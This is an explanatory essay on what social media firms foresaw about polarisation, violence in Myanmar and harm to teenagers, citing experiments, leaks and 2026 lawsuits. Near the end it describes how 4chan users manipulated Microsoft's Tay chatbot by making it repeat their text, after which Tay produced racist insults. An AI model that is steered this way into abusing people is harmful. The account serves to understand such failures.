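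Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used bots to separate the influence of YouTube's recommendations from that of the viewer's own choices. Several bots first copied a real person's viewing history. One bot then kept copying that person, while the others followed only the recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the real person, and the gap was widest for heavy partisans. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video stopped reflecting its earlier partisan viewing after about 30 videos.

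Narrow viewing may also change opinions less than people feared. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people balanced or slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little detectable effect on their political attitudes, at least in the short term.

The warning about filter bubbles was therefore partly right. People do sort themselves by interest and politics online, but their own choices seem to contribute more to this sorting than the software does. This is closer to Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model than to Pariser's book.

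The prediction that recommender systems would radicalise viewers is harder to judge. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and found that about 6% watched any video from an extremist channel. Most of these viewers already held hostile views about race or gender, and they usually arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites. The prediction looks wrong for the typical viewer since 2020.

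All these audits, however, examined YouTube after it had adopted Zunger's idea. YouTube says the change led Americans to spend 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) studied earlier years using 72 million comments and found that people moved from milder channels to extreme ones over several years, but comments cannot show whether recommendations moved them, so that question remains open for the years before 2019.

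The audits are also too small to rule out a rare effect. Even if recommendations had radicalised none of Chen's 1,181 participants, under the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as one in 394, or about five million people among two billion users.

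## Did Facebook and Twitter foresee political hostility and violence?

Facebook had to publish a list of its risks when it applied to sell shares to the public on 1 February 2012. It already had 845 million monthly users. The first risk listed in its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012) is that people might use the site less.

Several of the other risks concerned users. Facebook warned that hackers, software bugs or dishonest employees might expose people's information, and that outside developers who built apps for the site might break its data rules. It expected spam, malware and lawsuits over defamatory posts. It also conceded that its habit of moving quickly "may result in unintended outcomes". The warning about apps proved correct. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the maker of a personality quiz had passed data on tens of millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political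 consultancy.

Facebook's filing lists earthquakes among its risks, but not political polarisation, foreign interference in elections or incitement to violence, all of which became concerns later. The closest item is about expanding abroad, and includes "political, social, or economic instability" among the dangers. Facebook was warning that unrest might hurt its business, and did not mention that its product might feed the unrest. Filings describe risks to shareholders, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody at Facebook had thought of these harms.

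### The retweet button

Twitter's engineers had paid little attention to misuse either. Until 2009, anyone who wanted to repeat a tweet had to copy the text, paste it and type "RT" with the author's name. Chris Wetherell led the team that replaced this with a button. In BuzzFeed News' *How the Retweet Ruined the Internet*, Wetherell recalls that the team talked about earthquakes and other emergencies in which fast news would help. He also hoped the button would amplify people who were seldom heard. The question of what people would share came up only two or three times.

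The team that built Twitter's retweet button did not realize that copying and pasting had given people a moment to think before sharing a tweet. Wetherell, who led the team, saw the problem clearly in 2014 during Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, when participants spread attacks faster than their targets could answer. Andy Baio, a technologist, collected 316,669 Gamergate tweets from three days and found that 69% were retweets, though it is unclear how unusual that is without the share for an ordinary topic. When Wetherell raised his worries with other engineers, one replied that they didn't need to think about it. He later compared releasing the button to handing "a 4-year-old a loaded weapon".

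Wetherell was speaking ten years after the launch, but people tend to exaggerate their foresight in hindsight, so his admission that the subject hardly came up is fairly credible.

Twitter's leaders disagreed about the remedy. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, thought that people might be more careful if they added a comment when they retweeted. Jason Goldman, who had been head of product when Wetherell built the button, thought retweets with comments were the biggest problem, because people used them to mock each other. Twitter tried Dorsey's idea around the 2020 American election by opening a comment box whenever someone pressed the retweet button. Sharing fell by 20%, but 45% of the extra comments were a single word, and Twitter dropped the change in December.

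### Facebook rewards "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook added a share button to its mobile app in November 2012. Five years later, it faced the risk it had listed first in its filing, as people were commenting, liking and resharing less, and had been posting less about their own lives for years. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reconstructed the company's response from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had given to American regulators and Congress.

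Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced in January 2018 that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that this was better for people than passively watching videos, and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, promised more posts that inspire "back-and-forth discussion in the comments" and fewer from publishers. He also said Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. The company had therefore foreseen one way of gaming the new system, but people also argue under posts that don't ask for comments.

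Facebook had just over a month to choose the weight for each kind of response. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. It also studied experiments in which some people received slightly more likes or comments, to predict how much more they would post. A like earned 1 point, while an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5. A comment, or a reshare with text, earned 30 if it contained at least five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, for example by 0.3 if they were strangers.

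Long comments from twenty strangers earned a post 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180 points, more than likes from a hundred friends. A five-word insult earned as many points as a five-word condolence. The surveys had also found that many people cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a comment received the top weight.

At least one Facebook employee saw the danger, asking in an internal message whether counting a reaction as five likes would produce "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" (Nieman Lab, 2021). Facebook says it tested the new system three times on a subset of users before launch, but publishers and political parties had little reason to adapt their posts to a small trial.

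After the change launched, Facebook had good reason to expect political hostility. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled. He cited a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. That November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed received more clicks when the comments below them were negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. In April 2019 other researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team said 80% of the party's posts were negative, up from half before the change. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

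Peretti had lost traffic and the parties had reasons to blame someone else for their campaigns, so their complaints are weak evidence of how much the ranking changed. The evidence about angry reactions is stronger. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting the angry emoji were unusually likely to contain misinformation. Nieman Lab reports that when the company later gave that emoji no weight, people saw less misinformation and graphic violence and used Facebook as much as before.

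Staff proposed several other changes, with mixed success.

| Proposed change | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| Mix in more recommended video where the new ranking reduced daily use | Adopted in 11 countries by September 2018 |
| Stop boosting civic and health posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares | Adopted in spring 2020 |
| Remove that boost from all posts | Zuckerberg allowed tests in April 2020 but ruled out a launch that materially reduced interactions |
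| Give the angry emoji less weight | Cut from 5 points to 1.5, then to 0 in autumn 2020 |
| Rely less on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts | Expanded tests in August 2021 |

Facebook acted within months when it lost users in India because of the new ranking, but took about two years to remove the boost from civic and health posts. It could also demote a bad post by halving its score, but some posts scored so high, up to a billion, that they stayed at the top.

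Meta, Facebook's parent company, disputes much of this account. A spokeswoman told Metz that the ranking change was no "sea change", because Facebook already counted likes, comments and shares, and that substantial research had gone into it. A spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any ranking system and that Facebook had a team working to stop them. Zuckerberg said in October 2021 that advertisers do not want to appear beside angry posts.

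Haugen's documents also described a 2019 test of group recommendations, in which a Facebook researcher opened an account for an invented conservative mother in North Carolina. Within days Facebook was suggesting groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers. The company banned QAnon groups in October 2020. Another internal report, written after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, examined the groups that had spread false claims of a stolen election. Facebook had prepared for a repeat of the Russian interference of 2016. According to the report, it had good rules against networks of fake accounts but few against real people who organised to cause harm.

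### Myanmar

In 2012, only about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. That June, riots between Buddhists and the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, killed at least 80 people. The price of a SIM card later fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data. For many people, Facebook became the only site they visited. The dates and most of the staffing figures below come from Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018).

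| Date | Warnings and events | Reviewers of Burmese posts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, a documentary film-maker, warns a Facebook vice president about hate speech | Unknown |
| 2014 | Matt Schissler, a researcher, sends Facebook examples. A false rumour of rape sets off riots in Mandalay, and two men die | 1 Burmese speaker |
| 2015 | Schissler and David Madden, a technology entrepreneur, give talks at Facebook's headquarters | About 4, for 7.3 million users |
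| August 2017 onwards | The army attacks Rohingya villages, and some 700,000 people flee the country | Unknown |
| March 2018 | A UN investigator says Facebook has "turned into a beast" | Unknown |
| June 2018 | Facebook is hiring after Zuckerberg promises dozens more reviewers | About 60, for 18 million users |
| November 2018 | Facebook publishes an outside assessment of its effect on human rights | 99 |

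In 2015 there was one reviewer for every 1.8 million users. The vice president who met Callan put her in touch with two officials and a Facebook project for bringing developing countries online, but not with anyone who could fix the problem. People could post in Burmese, but the form for reporting a post was in English. Activists needed six weeks to get rid of a photograph of an aid worker labelled a traitor, because they had reported the picture and not the words above it. Even in 2018, Facebook's translation software turned a call to kill every member of the minority into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

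A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Myanmar's army and security forces had committed serious crimes under international law. The use of Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya featured prominently in its report, according to BSR's *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*. The mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective". In August 2018 Facebook banned 20 military officials and organisations.

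Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its record in Myanmar. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) draws on consultations with about 60 people and notes that local groups had been raising concerns since 2012. BSR rated further incitement as severe and highly likely. But it concluded that Facebook was only "linked" to the harm through its users' posts, and had not caused or contributed to it.

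Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, accepted on Facebook's behalf that it had not done enough before 2018. He reported that Facebook now found 63% of the hate speech it acted on before anyone complained, up from 13% in late 2017. That percentage leaves out everything Facebook failed to find, and in August 2018 Reuters had found more than 1,000 abusive items still online. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objects that news outlets treated the assessment as a confession, although its findings were milder. Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that Facebook's ranking had promoted the hatred, which would mean the company had contributed to it. If it did, it was through an earlier version of the ranking than the one introduced in January 2018, because most of the Rohingya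 had fled by then.

BSR also expected the 2020 election to be a flashpoint for hate speech and incitement, and advised Facebook to prepare. In February 2021 the army seized power, claiming that the election had been fraudulent, and Facebook banned the army entirely. BSR deserves some credit for picking out the election, but much less for its broader scenarios, in which "the military may relinquish power or seek to increase it".

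### Where foresight failed

By 2013, people who knew Myanmar had told Facebook's staff about the harm there, but the company did not give it high enough priority. Reviewers in Kuala Lumpur later earned at most about $1,000 a month, so fifty of them would have cost around $600,000 a year in wages, compared with Facebook's 2017 profit of $15.9 billion. In late 2018, BSR was still recommending research into how hate speech spread in Myanmar, which shows that the company had not measured the harm properly either.

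An employee had named the risk of the ranking change, and researchers had begun to measure it within a year, but managers were slow to act. The employee deserves credit for asking about a specific mechanism, although hindsight probably makes the question look more prominent than it was. By contrast, hardly anyone named the risk of the retweet button.

### How much does ranking affect hostility?

Experiments are a better guide to how ranking affects users than internal memos, which show what Facebook's staff believed. Meta let outside academics run several experiments during the 2020 American election. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and randomly assigned some of them a feed that showed the newest posts first for three months. These people spent much less time on the sites. They saw less uncivil language on Facebook,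 but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both sites. Their dislike of the other party did not detectably change.

In another experiment, the same group removed reshares from some Facebook users' feeds. Those users saw far less political news and knew less about current events, but their opinions didn't change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election and found almost no effect on polarisation.

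Meta welcomed the 2023 results as evidence that its platforms alone do not cause polarisation. But Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiments, so the comparison group was not using the normal ranking. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta controlled what the academics could study.

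Experiments on X, which was called Twitter until 2023, are less reassuring. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for about 800 users with the newest posts from accounts those users followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the ranking chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose.

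Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, found an effect on attitudes. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign and used a browser extension to reorder their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others. Those who saw fewer of them rated the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about two points colder. The researchers compared two points to the change in Americans' attitudes as a whole over about three years.

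Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) ran a seven-week experiment in 2023 with nearly 5,000 American users of X. Switching from a newest-first feed to one ranked by X's algorithm moved people's views on several issues to the right, but switching the algorithm off did not move them back. One reason was that people began following conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept following them after it was off. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the other party.

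The results conflict less than they seem. Piccardi's team moved hostile posts directly, whereas a newest-first feed removes some hostile posts and brings in others. The effects are also small enough for some experiments to miss. Ratings on a 100-point scale like Piccardi's typically have a standard deviation of about 20 points, so his effect is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Nyhan's team could rule out only effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations.

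None of these experiments measured violence, which is too rare to study in samples of this size. The best evidence comes from Germany, where Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) studied attacks on refugees. In weeks when anti-refugee posts were common on Facebook, attacks rose more in towns where more people used the site, and this difference shrank during internet and Facebook outages. That suggests social media can help spread violence, but it doesn't show how much of the effect is due to ranking.

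The feed experiments also do not measure the effect that the Polish party described. They changed what a few thousand people saw, while politicians and publishers kept writing for everyone else. To measure how ranking changes what politicians write, researchers would have to compare whole countries. Facebook created one possible comparison in 2018, when it weakened the new ranking in 11 countries but not elsewhere.

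## What did social media companies know about harm to teenagers, and when?

Instagram launched in 2010 and Snapchat in 2011. Nearly all the internal research on teenagers that has become public was done several years later, so it is better evidence of what the companies learned once people were using the apps than of what they predicted.

Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, claimed in 2017 that the creators of social media had knowingly exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology". If he was right, they foresaw at least the compulsive use. But Parker was speaking thirteen years after Facebook's launch and produced no document from the early years. A month after his remarks, when Facebook had about two billion monthly users, two of its researchers wrote in a public post that people tended to feel worse after a lot of passive scrolling.

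The table lists the main internal findings. "Full" means outsiders have been able to study the documents themselves. "Quoted" means the public has mostly seen extracts chosen by lawyers suing the company. Most of the quoted findings about Meta come from *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a selection by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project from a brief the plaintiffs filed in court. The entry on like counts comes from *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard working paper based on the documents that Frances Haugen leaked.

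| Date | What staff found | Use at the time | What the company did | Public form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 4 million Instagram users were under 13, the minimum age | 400 million a month | Began asking new users for their date of birth in December 2019 | Quoted |
| 2018 | 3.1% of American Facebook users had severe problems controlling their use, and 55% had mild ones | Over 2 billion a month | Published the 3.1% in 2019 | Partly quoted |
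| 2019 | Many girls with poor body image said Instagram made it worse | Over 1 billion a month | Launched reminders to take a break in December 2021 | Full |
| 2019–20 | Hiding like counts on Instagram made likes matter less but cost revenue | Over 1 billion a month | Made it optional in May 2021 | Full |
| 2019–20 | People felt better after a week without Meta's products | Over 2 billion a month | Stopped the study | Quoted |
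| 2020 | Making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default would lose 1.5 million of them a year | Over 1 billion a month | Did so for new users under 16 in July 2021, and for all teenagers from September 2024 | Quoted |
| 2022 | Snapchat received about 10,000 reports of sexual extortion a month | Over 360 million a day | Expanded its warnings about strangers in 2024 | Quoted |
| 2023 | A time limit barely reduced teenagers' use of TikTok | 150 million a month in the United States | Launched it anyway | Quoted |

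### Instagram's slides and Project Daisy

In 2019, Instagram's researchers wrote on a slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The Wall Street Journal published the line in September 2021. Meta responded by releasing two sets of slides with its own notes, and pointed out that the figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image. For each of eleven other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said that Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The researchers had also reported that 6% of American and 13% of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Meta replied that this came to about 1% of all teenagers surveyed.

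Meta was right about the denominators, but even 1% of the roughly 22 million American teenagers who used Instagram every day would be 220,000 people. The larger weakness is that teenagers were explaining their own feelings, and a girl who says Instagram made her feel worse cannot know how she would have felt without it.

Instagram got better evidence from Project Daisy because it could compare people who had the new feature with people who did not. Users with the feature could see the likes on their own posts but not the totals on other people's. According to the *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, likes became less important to these users, who reported good effects on themselves and others. One was relieved that nobody else would notice when a post got few likes. But people also found it harder to tell which posts were popular, and Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error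 of 0.9 percentage points. Instagram took in about $22 billion in 2020, so a full launch might have cost between $20 million and $420 million a year.

The research team called the launch "a judgment call" and tentatively recommended it for March 2020, partly because journalists, policymakers and academics liked the idea. It advised against launching on Facebook. Teenagers there had responded much as they did on Instagram, but they made up only about 5% of users, and older users had never worried much about likes. Instagram introduced the feature fourteen months late, and people had to switch it on themselves.

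The working paper criticises that choice because some of the teenagers who benefited in the test would never have switched the feature on. The criticism is fair, but the benefit was modest. Staff wrote in a 2020 slide for Mark Zuckerberg, quoted by the Wall Street Journal, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." So the delay probably did little damage to anyone's mental health.

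Zuckerberg's decision on beauty filters is harder to defend. In 2019 staff proposed disabling them, and several executives supported the proposal, including Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Zuckerberg refused. According to a lawsuit by Massachusetts, he wrote that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. Instagram could have produced such data by running a test, as it had just done with likes.

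### The halted study and other quotations

Meta ran a study with the survey firm Nielsen in which people stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week. Participants reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness, according to Tech Oversight Project. Meta ended the research and did not publish it. One employee asked whether, if the results leaked, the company would look like tobacco firms knowing that cigarettes were harmful "and then keeping that info to themselves".

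The two sides disagree about why Meta stopped the study. The campaign group writes that Meta cited harmful media coverage, which sounds like a fear of bad publicity. News reports on the same brief suggest instead that staff thought the "existing media narrative" had tainted the answers. People who had read that Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the company stopped because the method was flawed.

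Participants' expectations can bias such studies, because researchers can't give anyone a placebo for deleting an app. That is also a reason to design a better study, and nothing in the brief indicates that Meta did so at that point. But similar evidence was already public. In 2019, Hunt Allcott and other economists reported that Americans paid to leave Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations.

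Meta's treatment of its 2018 survey of 20,000 Facebook users looks worse. Its researchers published a paper reporting that 3.1% had severe problems, meaning they felt unable to control their use and said it seriously harmed their sleep, work or relationships. The plaintiffs say the researchers left out the 55% with milder problems. The milder problems may be little more than wishing to use Facebook less, but readers of the paper could not judge that.

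Selected quotations can mislead too. The campaign group says Meta "only began rolling out privacy-by-default features in 2024", but Instagram had made new accounts for under-16s private three years earlier.

The TikTok material became public by accident in October 2024, when journalists found that they could copy the blacked-out text from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company. According to the state, TikTok had worked out that people were likely to form a habit after 260 videos, which could take less than 35 minutes. It had also tested a daily limit of 60 minutes, which teenagers could override with a passcode. Their average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," a project manager wrote. TikTok accused the state of cherry-picking quotes and taking outdated documents out of context.

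The figure for sexual extortion on Snapchat comes from a lawsuit by New Mexico. In the brief against all four companies, the plaintiffs also quoted Snap executives who wrote that people with "the Snapchat addiction" had room for nothing else, and YouTube employees who thought that encouraging more frequent daily use did not fit well with efforts to improve wellbeing. Snap replied that the plaintiffs had misrepresented its app, which opens to a camera and has no public like counts. YouTube called the allegations untrue and said it was a streaming service, not a social network. Remarks like these show that someone at the company had identified a risk, but not how many teenagers it affected.

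In a 2021 Instagram survey, more than 8% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen someone on Instagram harm themselves, or threaten to, in the past week. In its public reports, Meta instead gave the share of all views that contained forbidden material, which was tiny. Both measures can be accurate because each user sees many posts. If one post in 10,000 shows self-harm and a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one that shows self-harm is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

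### The trials of 2026

On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million in civil penalties. The jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about adults sexually exploiting children on its apps, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, added $567 million and ordered new protections, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. He compared the harm Meta's platforms did to children to the pollution from factories. He did not ban autoplay or infinite scroll, because competitors use them too and a ban would have put Meta at a disadvantage. Meta said it would appeal.

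The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment, with Meta to pay 70%. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. The judge refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports, as did YouTube, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Meta maintains that teenage mental health is too complex to blame on a single app.

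A much larger case opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of breaking their consumer protection laws, and 29 states accused it of illegally collecting children's data. The eight jurors would only advise Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was to make the final ruling (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). In the first week, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had consistently put profit before safety. Mosseri had just begun to defend Instagram's record when the trial ended.

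On 26 August Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if rivals adopt similar protections (Deese, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, 2026). The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

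The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the settlement's terms. Users under 18 are limited to two hours a day, a limit only a parent can lift, and by default they receive no notifications during school hours. Meta must remove cosmetic surgery filters for them, the kind of change that Zuckerberg had rejected. It must also stop showing them like counts, a stricter rule than the one it tested in Project Daisy. European Union regulators have brought their own cases over addictive design.

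Because Meta settled, the judge never ruled on what the company knew. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026), but the companies have settled several before a verdict. In July a Florida teenager dropped a case against Meta days before trial, after the other three companies had settled (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). The second Los Angeles trial ended on 2 November, when Snap became the last of the four companies to settle with the two plaintiffs (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

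### What a jury must find about knowledge

To hold a company liable in California for negligently failing to warn, a jury must find that the company knew its product was likely to be dangerous in foreseeable use, or reasonably should have known, even if it never looked. The jury must also find that a reasonable company would have given a warning and that the lack of one was a substantial factor in the harm. Nine of the twelve jurors must agree that each point is more likely than not to be true.

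To award punitive damages, the jury also needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include a conscious disregard for people's safety. New Mexico's law against deceptive trade practices requires a company to have made a misleading statement "knowingly", but the state's courts count a statement as knowing if the company would have discovered the truth with reasonable care.

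A jury can reach any of these findings without deciding that someone predicted the harm before launch. The young woman in Los Angeles said she began using Instagram at nine, in about 2015. If Meta had first learned of a danger in 2014, it could still be liable for failing to warn her, even if nobody could have foreseen that danger when Instagram launched in 2010. The verdict also concerns only one person, so it doesn't settle the dispute over how much social media affects teenagers in general.

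### Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

Depression among American teenagers began to rise steeply in about 2012, as smartphones and social media spread. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist, believes that social media caused much of the rise. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, argues that most studies find weak or mixed links, which may exist because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Randomised experiments can separate the two explanations, because researchers choose at random who gives up social media.

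The largest of these comes from the research project on the 2020 American election that also tested Facebook's effect on political opinions. Allcott and colleagues (2025) reported the emotional results for about 35,000 users. People who left Facebook for six weeks before the election scored 0.060 standard deviations better on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041 overall and about 0.11 among women under 25.

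Reviews of smaller experiments disagree. Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues (2025) combined 32 randomised trials and found that cutting down on social media improved wellbeing by 0.17 standard deviations. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) reviewed only studies of complete abstinence, ten in all with 4,674 people, and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. Christopher Ferguson (2024) put the average effect in 27 experiments at 0.09 and could not distinguish it from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch object that Ferguson included experiments lasting less than a week, in which people may feel worse because they miss the apps.

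Almost all the volunteers were adults. Researchers have mostly had to study younger teenagers by following them over time, and the best of these studies also conflict. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to rise slightly the following year, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues (2025) followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester, England, from the age of 11 to 14, and found that heavier use did not predict later anxiety or depression. A randomised trial with some 4,000 pupils in Bradford, England, should provide better evidence, but its organisers do not expect results before 2027.

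Experiments on individuals may also understate the harm, because a student who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up.

Because Facebook opened to American colleges at different times, starting in 2004, researchers could measure its effect on whole communities. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared student health surveys from before and after it arrived at each college. They found that Facebook worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The result concerns college students and a much simpler Facebook, but it is the best evidence that the harm spreads beyond heavy users.

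Effects of this size would be impossible to detect in any one teenager. Suppose a fifth of a country's 25 million teenagers have serious symptoms of depression, and symptom scores follow a bell curve. If social media made everyone's score worse by 0.1 standard deviations, that share would rise to nearly 23%, adding about 730,000 teenagers. A company would need a randomised test of roughly 3,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that change in scores. Meta ran far larger tests of whether hiding likes reduced clicks on advertisements.

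### A failure to foresee, to measure or to act?

The companies' main failure on depression was not measuring whether their products contributed to it. Nobody could reasonably expect a student start-up spreading from college to college in 2004 to monitor its users' mental health. But by the time Instagram had hundreds of millions of users, Meta had the money and skill to run a long randomised study, and by 2017 its own researchers had publicly named the risk. The halted study lasted a week. Meta did cooperate with the much better study in 2020, but that was ten years after Instagram's launch, and the study did not cover young teenagers.

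On other harms, the companies had enough evidence to act but didn't. Meta knew that millions of children below its minimum age were using Instagram, and how many users it would lose by making accounts private. TikTok knew that its time limit barely reduced the time people spent on the app. According to the plaintiffs, Meta also used location data to send students notifications during school hours, and one employee joked about getting them to look at their phones under the desk in chemistry. Meta could have turned those notifications off without first resolving the science on depression.

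## What did the makers of earlier automated systems foresee?

Most of what social media companies knew about teenagers came out through lawsuits and leaks. Governments leave more records, and occasionally they publish their own error rates. Two commercial systems and two government ones from the decade before ChatGPT are useful to compare because some record survives of what people checked before or soon after each launch.

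### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the manner of a teenage girl, on Twitter. Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24, and it learned from talking to them. Within hours Tay was repeating racist posts and then writing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

No pre-launch risk assessment of Microsoft's chatbot Tay has become public. The nearest thing is an apology that Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, posted two days after the launch and that the AI Incident Database preserves. Lee wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay. He said the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

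Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, had organised the attack. Their simplest method was to tell Tay to repeat whatever they typed next. But Tay also picked up some of the attackers' language and used it on people who had not provoked it. According to the AI Incident Database, when someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler.

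XiaoIce, a chatbot similar to Tay, had 40 million users in China, and its success there had encouraged Microsoft. That success indicated only how such a bot would fare among people who behaved like XiaoIce's users. The volunteers in Microsoft's user studies had no reason to attack Tay.

Microsoft could have predicted this kind of attack on Tay, though perhaps not the specific trick, because Gamergate had shown two years earlier what an organised group could do on Twitter. Zoë Quinn, a game developer who had been Gamergate's main target and whom Tay also insulted, argued that designers who don't ask how their product could hurt someone have failed. Microsoft later said it had identified abuse as a risk, but it ranked that risk too low for a bot that learned from strangers in public. It did act quickly, which was easy because nobody yet depended on Tay.

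### Face recognition

Companies used to report the accuracy of face software as a single number. In 2014 Facebook's researchers reported 97.35% accuracy on a standard set of web photographs, in which about 77% of the faces were male and 83% white. Overall accuracy can be high even when a system fails badly on one group. If dark-skinned women make up 4% of a test set, and a system gets 35% of them wrong but only 1% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 97.6%.

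Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru looked for this kind of failure in *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three products that guess a person's sex from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

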